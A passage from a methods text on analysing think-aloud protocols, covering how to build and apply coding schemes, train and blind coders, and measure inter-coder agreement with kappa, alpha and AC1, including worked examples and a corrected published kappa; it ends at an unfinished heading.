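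The unspoken steps have no codes, but they stay in the model because it proposes how the whole task is done. *The Think-Aloud Protocol* (Carnegie Foundation, 2007) recounts Ericsson and Simon's comparison of a protocol to watching a dolphin that keeps diving. An observer sees the dolphin only when it surfaces and has to infer the rest of its path.

### Codes for the equation item

For the item "3x + 5 = 20, choose x from 3, 4, 5, 6", a state consists of the current form of the equation and the options still open. The operators change the equation when someone solves it algebraically and rule out options when someone tries them. The following scheme covers both approaches.

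| Code | What the solver does | What the solver might say | Will it be voiced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Reads the equation or the options | "three x plus five equals twenty" | Probably |
| Subtract | Removes the 5 to get 3x = 15 | "take away five"; "that leaves three x equals fifteen" | The result probably, the operation perhaps |
| Divide | Divides by 3 to get x = 5 | "fifteen over three is five" | May not be |
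| Reject | Tests a number in place of x and rejects it | "six would be eighteen plus five, too big" | Probably |
| Accept | Tests a number in place of x and finds that it works | "five threes are fifteen, plus five, yes" | Probably |
| Answer | Settles on a value | "it's five" | Probably |
| Outside | Talks about something other than solving the item | "I hate these"; "is that thing recording?" | Unpredictable |

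Several steps, such as recognising the type of equation and recalling that three fours are twelve, have no code because the verbalization theory gives little reason to expect them in speech. Some solvers may see at a glance that x is 5. Their protocols would contain only Read and Answer, as would those of solvers who did the algebra silently, so this scheme cannot be used to distinguish the two groups.

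The Outside code comes from neither route, but van Someren and colleagues recommend planning for talk outside the task. They also suggest codes for long silences and for actions such as writing something down. The timing of remarks outside the task can be informative. If a student complains about the room every time a calculation comes up, the calculations are probably hard for that student.

### Five requirements

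Van Someren and colleagues set five requirements for a coding scheme, although they accept that a scheme usually cannot meet them all completely. The scheme must be complete with respect to the model, which means it needs a code for every step in the model that solvers are likely to say aloud. If the equation scheme had no Divide code, coders would have nowhere to put "divide by three", and the step the developer cares about most would be missing from the results.

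The model and the verbalization theory must also justify the codes. If a coder used a "confused" code for the "um" in line 4 of the invented protocol, the developer could not compare the count of confused segments with any prediction, because neither route contains a step called confusion.

The codes have to match the size of the segments. The grammatical segmentation of the invented protocol puts "try four, that's twelve plus five, seventeen, no" in one segment, which would need three codes if choosing an option, calculating and comparing were coded separately. The table therefore has a single code for a whole failed test. When a step spans more than one segment, as Subtract does in lines 2 and 3, the coder can group the segments into an episode.

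People who did not help design the scheme must be able to use it, so it has to be unambiguous. *Coding the Data*, the next chapter of the textbook that contains *Segmenting the Data*, recommends writing the scheme as directions to a coder. The directions should name the unit and define each code, then list the kinds of cases it includes, with examples. An entry for Reject might read as follows:

> This code applies to any segment in which the speaker considers a number as the value of x and rejects it. The number can be an answer option, a value obtained by algebra or any other number. A rejection counts even without a full calculation ("six is way too big"). The code does not apply to numbers that the speaker mentions without judging them.

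*Coding the Data* quotes a handbook that calls for codebooks complete enough to almost eliminate differences between coders. The chapter argues that this is impossible because interpreting language always takes judgement, which good directions can only guide. When coders keep wanting to give a segment two codes, the chapter advises checking whether the scheme has mixed two questions. One student in its example said, "I'm a real procrastinator, so I just start writing without an outline", which mentions both a writing process and a problem with it. Coders can record both by giving the segment one code for its topic and another for whether it mentions a problem.

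Finally, coders should be able to recognise each step without its context. This matters most when the researcher wants to test the order of the steps. A student who has found x = 5 by algebra may check it by saying "five threes are fifteen, plus five, yes", and a student who is trying the options may say the same words. If the scheme had separate codes for "checking" and "trying", coders would have to look at what came before to choose between them. The codes would then not be independent evidence about the order, because the coders would have used the order to choose them. The single code Accept covers both cases, and the researcher can see afterwards whether a Divide came first.

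### Why some segments should stay uncoded

A coding scheme needs a code for every part of the model, but not for every segment of the protocol. Van Someren and colleagues treat the model's coverage of the protocol as a hypothesis, so a segment that fits no code suggests thinking that the model does not explain.

Line 5 of the invented protocol, "well it has to be one of these", fits none of the codes. The model has an algebraic route and an option-trying route, but no step for switching from one to the other. The remark is about solving the item, so it does not belong under Outside either. A new code called "thinking about the problem" would cover line 5, but it would also fit almost anything else a solver could say, so the protocol would appear to support the model whatever the solver did. The coder should leave line 5 uncoded and treat it as evidence against a model in which solvers stick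 to one route.

VanLehn's analysis of the Tower of Hanoi shows how to keep such a count. The protocol contained 130 moves and 41 statements of goals, 171 items in all. The model explained 166 of them but also predicted two goal statements that the woman never made. VanLehn subtracted these and reported a fit of (166 − 2)/171, or 96%, while acknowledging that the calculation was quite ad hoc. Most of that figure comes from the moves, which hardly changed from one solution to the next. The evidence about her strategies comes from the goal statements, and for those alone the same calculation gives (37 − 2)/41, or 85%. That is still a good fit, but VanLehn wrote some of the rules after seeing this protocol, so neither percentage shows how well the rules would fit another person's protocol.

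### Hamel's codes for architects

In his study of architects, Ronald Hamel turned a task analysis into a coding scheme for a much less orderly task. He read the literature on design and asked 15 architects to describe their work. From this he identified activities such as gathering information, splitting the problem into parts, combining the partial solutions and styling the result. He then took account of the limits of working memory, which architects get around by organising information into smaller packages and making notes and sketches.

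The resulting model has four levels: the task as a whole, analysis, synthesis and styling. Each level has phases of orientation, execution and evaluation. Most codes combine a letter for the level with a letter for the phase and a number for the activity. Here are some lines from the protocol of the architect who designed a water tub:

| Line | What the architect said or did | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
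| 12 | "but maybe we can with er do something with that shack" | SO2 | Synthesis, orientation: estimating how parts of the design might combine |
| 13 | "water I'll just put tap" | AO2-10 | Analysis, orientation: using own knowledge about functions |
| 16 | Sketches a water tub | SX9 | Synthesis, execution: drawing in perspective |
| 18 | "and that you turn off in winter" | SX9 | Synthesis, execution: drawing in perspective |
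| 21 | "then they can still mess about ... with water" | SE1 | Synthesis, evaluation: checking against expectations |

The scheme has 171 possible codes just for orientation during analysis, one for each combination of nine sources of information and 19 subjects, though many would rarely occur. It also includes codes for interruptions such as ordering coffee.

The scheme does not fully meet the requirement of context independence. A coder would code line 18 as drawing in perspective only after seeing that the architect had started sketching two lines earlier. Other codes depend on what comes next. Work on a diagram gets an execution code if the architect then evaluates or redraws it. Otherwise it gets the code SE3, which belongs to the evaluation phase. A researcher who wants to know how often architects evaluate their work would have to remove the SE3 segments first, because they contain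 work that the architect did not evaluate.

### Schoenfeld's episodes

Hamel's codes apply only to architecture. Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, wanted categories that would fit any mathematics problem. Schoenfeld (1981), in *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving*, set out a framework for studying the "managerial" side of problem solving, meaning how people decide what to work on and when to stop. He developed the categories from recordings of people solving unfamiliar problems. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, give short definitions, which they wrote for coding sentences by a language model:

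- Read: repeating the question.
- Analyze: recalling relevant theory, working out relationships or introducing symbols.
- Explore: generating ideas or making guesses.
- Plan: announcing the next step.
- Implement: carrying out a planned strategy.
- Verify: judging whether something is correct.

Schoenfeld applied the categories to whole stretches of work and plotted them against time. One graph in his *Learning to think mathematically* shows two students who read a problem, quickly chose an approach and pursued it for the rest of their 20 minutes. Afterwards they could not say how it would have helped. About 60% of the attempts in his more than one hundred videotapes followed this pattern, compared with fewer than 20% of attempts after his problem-solving course. Another graph shows a mathematician who spent more than half the time making sense of a problem and then solved it, despite starting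 with fewer of the relevant facts at hand than most of the students.

The mathematician also commented on his own progress, such as saying that he didn't know where to start. Schoenfeld marked these comments with small triangles on the graph but did not give them a category. Li and colleagues made such comments a seventh category, Monitor, which covers hesitation and self-checking between other steps. They coded every sentence, a smaller unit than Schoenfeld's, so a sentence like "But wait, hold on" needed its own code.

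Scott (1994) notes that Schoenfeld devised the method to document control decisions. It works well for that purpose and allows comparisons between very different problems, but it is too general for the equation item. Subtracting 5 and dividing by 3 would both be coded as Implement, so the developer could not tell from the codes whether a student had skipped the division. Trying the answer options would be coded as Explore if the student were guessing, but might be coded as Plan and Implement if the student first announced, "I'll just go through them all". A developer could use Schoenfeld's categories to study how students manage their time, but would need codes specific to the item to find out whether students undid the operations in the equation.

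### Fixing the scheme in advance or revising it from the data

The equation scheme came entirely from an analysis of the item. Researchers can also start from the transcripts, as Chi's verbal analysis partly does, and ask what code would describe each segment. *Coding the Data* allows both starting points. The chapter describes a "start list" of codes that can come from theory, the contrasts built into the study or the researcher's intuition, and that the researcher should expect to change after applying it to a sample.

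The main argument for fixing the codes in advance is that the protocols can then contradict the model. If the researcher adds a code whenever a segment doesn't fit, the finished scheme will fit those protocols however people solved the problem. Working only from transcripts can also be slow. Van Someren and colleagues describe a cycle in which the researcher gets an idea from one fragment, qualifies it because of the context, and then finds it in a different form in the next protocol or not at all.

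The argument for revising the scheme is that task analyses miss things. Van Someren and colleagues asked a 12-year-old how many fewer sweets Irene has than Diana, if Irene has 6 fewer than Suzanne and Diana has 5 more than Suzanne. From their task analysis, they expected the child to recognise a familiar kind of situation and apply the matching calculation. She tried this, but she also took "more" as a cue to add and "less" as a cue to subtract, guessed how many sweets Suzanne had, and eventually gave up. Their model did not allow for someone mixing parts of several methods. With one code per method, coders would have had to pick whichever seemed closest, and the codes would have hidden the mixing, which is the most likely reason she got stuck.

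Van Someren and colleagues recommend combining sources, starting with the clearest, but insist that researchers should not test a model on the data they used to build it. They use pilot protocols, which are trial recordings excluded from the final results, to see which steps people voice and where the definitions are unclear. Pilots can also reveal differences in wording, such as one student saying "take the five over" where another says "minus five". If wording varies a lot, the researcher can use part of each person's protocol to adapt the scheme to that person. In Li and colleagues' pilot, two of them each coded five solutions with a draft guide. They then revised the definitions and examples before training three people to code the rest.

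*Coding the Data* suggests developing a scheme on 200 to 500 segments, if they are short, taken from both sides of the contrast the study will make. The invented protocol has eight segments when divided by grammar, so 200 segments would take about 25 students. That is a lot for a single item, so a developer might prefer to pilot the scheme on several similar equations with fewer students.

Suppose the developer does this and finds that several students start the algebra and then turn to the options, like the solver in the invented protocol. The developer can add a switching step to the model and a Switch code to the scheme, which would cover "Well it has to be one of these". The developer should then stop changing the scheme and apply it to protocols from new students, where any uncoded segments will count against the revised model.

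## Assigning the codes: coders, context and disputed segments

Once the scheme is ready, coders read each segment and choose its code. Van Someren and colleagues recommend coders from outside the project who have no stake in the result. They advise against using the researcher who built the model, even though that person knows the codes best, because someone attached to a hypothesis will find it hard to code objectively. At least two people should code the same material separately.

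### Choosing and training coders

Outside coders sometimes know too little about the task. Anyone who remembers school algebra can recognise "take away five", so a developer working on the equation item could hire almost any student. But Ronald Hamel's codes for architects require some knowledge of design, so a researcher using them might need to hire an architect, preferably one who has not heard the theory that designing runs in cycles.

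The pilot protocols that the researcher used to revise the scheme are good training material, because coders can discuss them at length without affecting the results. *Addressing some Common Problems in Transcript Analysis*, a 2001 article by Patrick Fahy, reports that agreement in pilot tests of one coding tool ranged from 70% to 94%, depending on how much training and practice the coders had. An agreement figure therefore reflects the particular coders as well as the scheme, and a new team with only the written definitions may agree less often.

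The written instructions should contain everything the coders need. Krippendorff's *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, tells the researcher to write the instructions without referring to the particular texts. The coders then apply them independently. If a coder invents a new code, the researcher ignores it for the time being and treats it as a suggestion for improving the instructions. If the researcher tells the coders during training that "take the five over" counts as Subtract, and does not add this to the instructions, the coders will agree with each other but nobody else could reproduce their codes.

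Campbell and colleagues describe a large interview project that compared each coder's work with a "master coding" by the lead researcher. The target was 90% agreement, and the project dismissed coders who still fell short after the fourth round. This is an effective way to get consistent coding, but it keeps coders who read the transcripts as the lead researcher does, so their agreement is weak evidence that an outsider would read the transcripts the same way.

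Coders also make more mistakes when they have to remember many codes. Campbell and colleagues had 60 codes, so they split the scheme in half and went through each transcript twice, using one half each time, and their agreement improved. The equation scheme has seven codes, which a coder can keep in view on a single sheet of paper.

### Hiding the condition and the answer

Van Someren and colleagues recommend telling coders as little as possible about the purpose of the study. If the study compares students from two teaching programmes, coders should not know which programme a student attended. They also should not know whether the final answer was right. In their example, someone solving a word problem says "the answer is 15". A coder will be inclined to hear another wild guess if the person has been confused and made many errors, but the result of a calculation if the person has been working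 methodically.

A researcher can easily remove a score or a group label from a transcript, but a correct answer that the solver says aloud is harder to hide. The invented protocol ends with "so it's five". The researcher could code such closing statements separately and delete them from the coders' copies, but anyone reading the whole protocol would still learn the result from "twenty, yes".

Campbell and colleagues, by contrast, told their assistant the purpose of the coding and provided a detailed description of the project to read. This made sense because they wanted to find every passage on a theme, not test a prediction, and an assistant who did not understand the theme would have missed some. Informing the coder is riskier when a test developer hopes to show that students solve equations algebraically, because a coder who knows this may code other methods as algebra.

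### What neighbouring segments add

Coders often need the surrounding talk to understand a segment. In an example from Michelene Chi's work on verbal analysis, a student mentions the lungs, and a coder can work out what the student meant only from something said many sentences later. In an invented case of this kind, a student says, "the blood goes to the lungs." The student may think of the lungs as another organ that needs blood, or as the place where blood takes up oxygen. Twenty sentences later the student says, "so it's already got its oxygen when it comes back to the heart." A coder who has read this far can go back and credit the student with the second idea.

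Even then, the coder could be wrong. The student may have worked out the role of the lungs somewhere in those twenty sentences. The later remark would then show what the student knew by the end, but not what the earlier remark meant. This matters mainly if the researcher wants to know when the student understood the lungs, rather than only whether the student understood them by the end of the session.

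Context causes a more serious problem in protocol analysis, where the researcher compares the order of the codes with a predicted order. Suppose a coder knows that the model's algebraic route runs Read, Subtract, Divide, Answer, and has just coded "that leaves three x equals fifteen" as Subtract. The next segment is "so x is, um". The coder may assume that the solver is starting to divide, because division comes next in the model, and code the segment as Divide. The codes then match the predicted order even though the solver never mentioned dividing, so they cannot be used to test that prediction.

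A second coder might not catch this, because they could make the same inference from the same model and transcript, and the two coders would then agree perfectly.

### Coding segments singly and in shuffled order

To remove the context, Van Someren and colleagues suggest shuffling the protocols of different people and distributing them at random among the coders. Where possible, the researcher should also cut each protocol into pieces just large enough to code reliably and shuffle the pieces.

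Crutcher, Ericsson and Wichura (1994), in *Improving the Encoding of Verbal Reports by Using MPAS*, describe a program that presents segments to coders out of context. The researcher puts the segments from everyone in an experiment into one file. MPAS picks a segment at random and shows it to the coder without the person's number or experimental condition. The coder types a code, which the program stores before showing another segment. Human coders make every decision, whereas fully automatic systems assign the codes themselves. Coding everyone's segments together also makes it harder to remember what the same person said earlier. In a pool of 200 segments from 25 students, the segment shown before "so x is, um" would probably come from somebody else.

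MPAS needs typed transcripts. Robert Crutcher's later program, CAPAS, plays the recorded segments aloud in random order, so nobody has to type them. Crutcher compared the two programs on 20 short reports, which lasted just over four minutes in total. The reports came from a study in which people had learned Spanish words by linking them to English ones, such as picturing a dog eating a pear to remember that "perro" means "dog". With MPAS, typing the reports took about 17 minutes and coding them about 4. With CAPAS, preparing the sound files took a little over 2 minutes and coding took about 6. The total fell from 21 minutes to 8, although coding took longer, probably because listening is slower than reading.

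The sound can also give coders some of the information that MPAS hides, because a coder may recognise a voice and remember what that person said before. Crutcher found this difficult when coding many people at once, and was looking for ways to disguise the voices. CAPAS is also practical only for short reports, and a researcher who skips transcription has no text to scan later for patterns.

Both programs allow coders some context. In the vocabulary study, coders needed to see the word pair and the link a person had learned to judge whether that person had remembered correctly, so CAPAS can display such information beside each segment. For the equation item, the researcher could show "3x + 5 = 20" and the four options with every segment. This would help coders understand the numbers without revealing what the solver had just done.

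If the invented protocol is divided by grammar and a coder sees its eight segments one at a time, six are still easy to code. For example, "So I take the five over" and "that leaves three x equals fifteen" are Subtract, and "try four, that's twelve plus five, seventeen, no" is Reject. The other two, "so x is, um" and "well it has to be one of these", remain uncoded. The solver stopped doing algebra at these points and turned to the options, so a coder who left them blank would have recorded the protocol more accurately than one who used the context to choose Divide.

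Shuffling would cause more difficulty with smaller segments, such as "seventeen, no" on its own. Coders also cannot group shuffled segments into episodes, so the researcher has to group them afterwards by rule. The rule might combine neighbouring Subtract segments into one step but keep neighbouring Reject segments apart, because each Reject segment is a separate attempt.

Some protocols become unintelligible when cut up, and van Someren and colleagues say that researchers must then accept coding in context. Researchers can limit this to the segments that coders cannot interpret alone. Coders first code the shuffled segments, leaving blank any they cannot interpret. They then read the full transcript and try the blanks again, recording these codes separately in the program or in a second column. The researcher can use the first set of codes to test the order of the steps and the second to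 describe what the student understood. Chi's student would get credit for knowing about the lungs in the second set, and the first set would stay the same.

### Disagreements and segments nobody can interpret

Two coders will code some segments differently. *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a set of teaching notes from Third Bit, identifies coding together as the most common mistake. Two people discuss each item, write down the same label, and then report high agreement as evidence that the scheme is clear. Their reasoning is circular because they reached that agreement by discussing the items.

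Coders should finish a whole batch before they discuss any of it. If they talk after every segment, each decision affects how they code the next one, and their later codes are no longer independent. Garrison, Cleveland-Innes and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting methodological issues in transcript analysis*, had two coders label messages from online university courses and meet after each transcript. They warn that discussion permanently changes how coders approach the material and that their individual views are difficult to recover later. A researcher should save a copy of the original codes before the first meeting.

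Disagreements have different causes, and coders can help identify them by marking how sure they are. If one coder is confident that "five threes are fifteen, plus five, yes" is Accept and the other is equally confident that it is Answer, the definitions probably overlap, and the researcher should rewrite them. If neither coder can tell what the solver was doing in "so x is, um", a better definition will not help because the information is missing from the protocol, and making them choose would only produce guesses.

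Segments such as "so x is, um" should have their own category, "cannot interpret", and their number should be reported. Segments that are clear but fit no code, such as "well it has to be one of these", should be counted separately. Only these count against the model, because nobody knows what the uninterpretable ones show. If both kinds are labelled "uncoded", the reader cannot tell a weak model from an unclear recording.

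How researchers count undecided cases can noticeably change the level of agreement they report. In one of the transcripts that Garrison and colleagues analysed, the coders agreed on 18 of 43 messages at first and on another 13 after discussion. Six remained in dispute, and the coders referred another six to the lead researchers for help. Agreement after discussion was 72% (31 of 43) if all the messages count, and 84% (31 of 37) if the six referred messages are left out. Both figures are legitimate, but readers need the counts to see why they differ.

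If agreement before discussion is low, the researcher should revise the scheme rather than persuade the coders to agree. Campbell and colleagues dropped or merged unreliable codes, clarified the definitions and tried again with a different transcript. They used 11 transcripts before they were satisfied. They also warn against simplifying a scheme until it no longer records what the study is about. Merging Subtract and Divide, for example, would end disagreements over which of the two codes applies, but the coding would no longer show the step the developer cares about most.

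### The case for negotiated agreement

Campbell and colleagues revised their coding scheme, but their agreement before discussion still levelled off at 54% for all the codes and 65% for the nine broadest. They suspected that the scheme was only part of the cause. The lead researcher knew far more about policy research organisations than the assistant, an undergraduate, and could recognise meanings that the assistant missed.

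Campbell and colleagues therefore turned to negotiated agreement, in which coders work separately, explain their choices and try to settle each difference. This raised agreement to 96% for all the codes and 97% for the broad ones. The coders settled 91% of their initial disagreements. The assistant gave way in 69% of these cases and the lead researcher in 31%. Campbell and colleagues concluded that the scheme was sound when knowledgeable coders used it. The lead researcher then coded all 101 interviews with the codes that required the most background knowledge, and the assistant handled simple ones such as the names of organisations.

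They argue that a disagreement between an expert and a beginner may reflect only the beginner's inexperience. In discussion, the expert can point out what the beginner missed, and the beginner can catch the expert's slips. Garrison and colleagues make a similar case for coders who are new to a scheme. In four transcripts, their coders initially agreed on between 27% and 68% of the messages, and discussion raised this to between 72% and 98%. The initial figures are low partly because a message counted as agreed only if the coders matched on three separate judgements. If they had matched on each judgement 75% of the time, independently of the others, they would have matched on all three only 42% of the time.

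The objection to discussion is that it also favors the more persuasive or more senior coder. Garrison and colleagues describe it as slow, arduous work in which each coder has to advocate for their own codes, and a persuasive coder can get a bad code accepted. An assistant may also hesitate to contradict the professor who hired them. Campbell and colleagues raise this problem themselves, adding that even a facial expression or a change of tone could influence the outcome, and that it is probably impossible to know for sure whether this happened.

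They reply that they discussed why the assistant tended to yield and agreed that rank was not a serious problem. They had worked together for months and were comfortable with each other. The lead researcher yielded in almost a third of the settled cases, and the assistant refused to yield often enough that 9% of the disagreements were never settled.

This makes outright intimidation unlikely, but the assistant may still have given way too often. Campbell and colleagues also report that 87% of the lead researcher's original codes were "correct", meaning that they survived the negotiation, compared with 75% of the assistant's. These figures appear to refer to the broad codes. The lead researcher's score went up every time the assistant gave way, for whatever reason, so the percentages don't show whether the lead researcher was right.

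A third coder who knows the subject about as well as the lead researcher could provide better evidence of why the assistant conceded. This coder should see the disputed passages with both proposed codes, but not who proposed which. If the third coder usually sides with the lead researcher, the lead researcher's greater knowledge is a good explanation for the concessions. Rank or persuasion becomes more likely if the third coder sides with each about equally often.

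The equation item needs less negotiation because two students can learn the scheme equally well. They can still discuss their differences to produce a single set of codes for the analysis. However, agreement, whether a percentage or kappa, should be calculated from the codes they assigned before that discussion, because those codes provide the evidence that the scheme works.

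## Measuring agreement between coders

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of segments to which two coders independently gave the same code. Van Someren and colleagues illustrate it with a protocol of eight segments and a scheme with only two codes, A and B:

| | Coder 2 chose A | Coder 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 chose A | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Coder 1 chose B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
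| Total | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The coders agreed on the 5 + 1 = 6 segments on the diagonal, so the observed agreement, Aₒ, is 6/8 = 0.75.

Percentage agreement is hard to interpret because coders who paid no attention to the transcript would also agree sometimes. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people choosing at random will agree half the time if there are two codes but only a third of the time if there are three. A scheme with fewer codes therefore tends to get a higher percentage even if it is no clearer. Chance agreement also rises when one code is much more common than the others.

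### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, corrects for chance with the formula

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

where Aₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. The top of the fraction is the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for anything worse.

To calculate Aₑ, Cohen imagined that each coder assigns codes at random but uses each code as often as before. In the example, coder 1 would choose A with probability 7/8 and coder 2 with probability 5/8, so both would choose A with probability 7/8 × 5/8 = 35/64. Both would choose B with probability 1/8 × 3/8 = 3/64. Aₑ is the sum, 38/64 = 0.594, and

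κ = (0.750 − 0.594) / (1 − 0.594) = 0.38

The coders therefore achieved 38% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Their 75% agreement is much less impressive given that they would reach 59% by chance alone.

### Other definitions of chance

Other coefficients define chance differently, and they can give quite different values for the same codes:

| Coefficient | What would happen by chance | Aₑ | Result for the eight segments |
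|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | No correction | None | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each coder assigns codes at random, in that coder's own proportions | 0.594 | 0.38 |
| Fleiss' kappa | All coders assign codes at random, in the same pooled proportions | 0.625 | 0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Someone draws two codes from the pool without replacing the first | 0.600 | 0.38 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Coders guess on some segments and know the answer on the rest | 0.375 | 0.60 |

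Joseph Fleiss designed his coefficient in 1971 for any number of coders. Aₒ is the share of coder pairs who agree on a segment, averaged over all segments. Aₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is the sum of pₖ² over all codes, where pₖ is the share of all assignments that used code k. In the example, A accounts for 12 of the 16 assignments and B for 4, so Aₑ = 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

Suppose a third coder labels the same eight segments, choosing B for the segment that both others coded B and for one of the two disputed segments, and A for the rest. All three coders agree on six segments. On each of the other two, only one of the three pairs of coders agrees. Aₒ is therefore (6 + 1/3 + 1/3)/8 = 0.833. The pooled proportions are still 75% and 25%, so Fleiss' kappa is (0.833 − 0.625)/0.375 = 0.56.

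The name "Fleiss' kappa" is misleading, because Fleiss extended William Scott's pi, an older coefficient for two coders, rather than Cohen's kappa. For two coders, Fleiss' kappa equals pi and is never higher than Cohen's kappa. Researchers who report a kappa should therefore specify which one they used.

Krippendorff's alpha for codes has the same form as his alpha for segment boundaries, 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. If all disagreements count equally, Dₒ is 1 − Aₒ. Dₑ is the probability that two codes drawn from the pool will differ:

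Dₑ = 1 − Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of codes assigned and nₖ is how many of them were code k. In the example, Dₑ = 1 − (12 × 11 + 4 × 3)/(16 × 15) = 0.40, so α = 1 − 0.25/0.40 = 0.375. The only difference from Fleiss' method is that the first code does not go back into the pool, which hardly matters once there are a few hundred segments.

Alpha's main practical advantage is that it allows gaps in the data. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers and 12 units in which 7 of the 48 values are missing. One unit has only one value, which drops out because there is nothing to compare it with, and alpha for the rest is 0.743. A researcher whose third coder finished only half of the transcripts could use alpha without discarding that coder's work.

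Alpha can also give some disagreements more weight than others. In the equation scheme, confusing Accept with Answer matters less than confusing Accept with Divide, so the researcher could count the first as half a disagreement. But the weights affect the result, and there is seldom an obvious way to choose them, so the researcher should set them before seeing the codes.

AC1 comes from Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Gwet assumes that coders recognise the right code for most segments and guess only when unsure, so that chance can affect only the guesses. If there are two codes and at least one coder is guessing, the two will agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so Gwet estimates it from p, the pooled share of one of the codes. An even split suggests a lot of guessing and a lopsided one suggests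 little. The estimate is 4p(1 − p), and half of that is the chance agreement:

Aₑ = 2p(1 − p)

For the eight segments, the expected chance agreement Aₑ is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, so AC1 = (0.75 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.60. With q codes, Aₑ = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(q − 1).

The choice between Cohen's kappa and the pooled coefficients depends on what the researcher wants to know. Coder 2 used code B three times as often as coder 1. Cohen's formula treats this difference as a fixed habit of these two people, so it expects less agreement by chance and gives a higher coefficient for the same observed agreement. But researchers usually check agreement to learn whether other coders with the same instructions would produce the same codes. Artstein and Poesio recommend a pooled coefficient for that purpose, because differences in coders' habits make coding harder to reproduce. This seems right in principle,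 but the choice rarely matters much. In a study with 18 coders, they found that alpha and a version of it with individual proportions never differed beyond the third decimal place.

### An error in a published kappa

Van Someren and colleagues also give a larger example, with 98 segments and five codes:

| | Coder 2 chose A | Coder 2 chose B | Coder 2 chose C | Coder 2 chose D | Coder 2 chose E | Coder 1's total |
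|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 chose A | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Coder 1 chose B | 1 | 48 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Coder 1 chose C | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Coder 1 chose D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Coder 1 chose E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Coder 2's total | 8 | 50 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 98 |

They give the sum of the diagonal as 81, which makes the agreement 0.83 and kappa 0.72. But 6 + 48 + 17 + 5 + 2 is 78. All the rows and columns add up to their printed totals, so the mistake is in this sum and not in one of the cells. The corrected calculation is:

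1. Aₒ = 78/98 = 0.796.
2. Aₑ = (8 × 8 + 60 × 50 + 20 × 30 + 8 × 5 + 2 × 5)/98² = 3,714/9,604 = 0.387.
3. κ = (0.796 − 0.387)/(1 − 0.387) = 0.67.

Van Someren and colleagues consider a kappa above 0.70 acceptable and strongly advise improving the coding scheme if it is lower. The coding in their own example does not meet this standard. Fleiss' kappa and alpha are almost the same as Cohen's kappa, at 0.66 and 0.67, but AC1 is 0.76. The same codes would therefore pass if a researcher switched to AC1 and kept the 0.70 threshold.

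Easy segments can have a similar effect. Van Someren and colleagues advise leaving out irrelevant parts of the protocol, such as comments on the situation or reading the text aloud, because they inflate reliability. Suppose the researcher adds 20 segments in which the solver reads out the problem, and both coders label them all Read. Agreement rises to 98/118 = 0.83 and kappa to 0.76, although the coders are no better at telling the original five codes apart.

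### Why a rare code can make kappa zero

Suppose two coders label 100 segments. Coder 1 chooses A for all of them, and coder 2 chooses A for 99 and B for one. They agree on 99% of the segments. The agreement expected by chance is 1 × 0.99 for A plus 0 × 0.01 for B, which is also 99%, so kappa is zero. If they had instead agreed on A for 50 segments and B for 49, and differed on one, kappa would be 0.98.

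Many researchers call the first result a paradox. Gwet gives an example in which two raters judge whether each of 125 people has a certain trait. Both say yes for 118 people, they disagree about seven, and they never both say no. They agree on 94% of the cases, yet pi (Fleiss' kappa for two raters) is −0.03. Gwet argues that these raters clearly agree well, so the coefficient must be wrong. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

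Gwet argues that kappa depends heavily on how common a trait is, even if the raters' skill stays the same. Suppose two coders each have a 95% chance of being right about any segment, whether or not it contains the trait. They will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, however common the trait is. But by Gwet's formulas, kappa is 0.81 if half the segments contain the trait, 0.61 if a tenth do, and 0.14 if only one in a hundred does.

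Artstein and Poesio accept that the result is surprising but think it is justified. Reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and when nearly everything belongs to one category, coders can agree almost all the time without being able to do this. They show that when a code is rare and both coders use it equally often, kappa is close to the share of one coder's uses that the other coder matched. In Gwet's example, the raters gave seven "no" ratings in total, but never for the same person. These ratings would be almost useless for identifying the people without the trait.

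Artstein gives a clearer example from the annotation of scientific text. In a source of about 19,000 words and symbols, around 200 were in passages about renaming genes. If two annotators each marked a completely different set of 200, they would still agree on 98% of the text. AC1 would also be 0.98, while kappa would be −0.01. Kappa correctly indicates poor agreement here, because the annotators were looking for these passages and would not have agreed on a single word of them.

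The coders are still right 95% of the time when the code is rare, but that accuracy is far too low for identifying rare cases. In 1,000 segments with 10 real cases, each coder would find 9 or 10 of them but would also mark about 50 other segments by mistake, so roughly five in every six marks would be wrong. The kappa of 0.14 reflects this.

Kappa is therefore the better guide when a conclusion depends on the rare code. If only a few students say that they are dividing by three, a developer who wants to count them needs to know whether the coders picked out the same segments. But a kappa of zero does not always show that coders cannot recognise a code. In the example with 100 segments, only one coder used B, and only once. If both coders had also labelled one other segment B, agreement would still be 99%, but kappa would be 0.66. When one segment can change kappa this much, the researcher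 needs more segments that might be B to judge whether the coders can recognise it.

Van Someren and colleagues recommend reporting both percentage agreement and kappa, since they consider the percentage optimistic and kappa conservative. Including the full table of codes is even better, because it shows how many examples of the rare code occurred and lets readers calculate any other coefficient.

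### How high kappa should be

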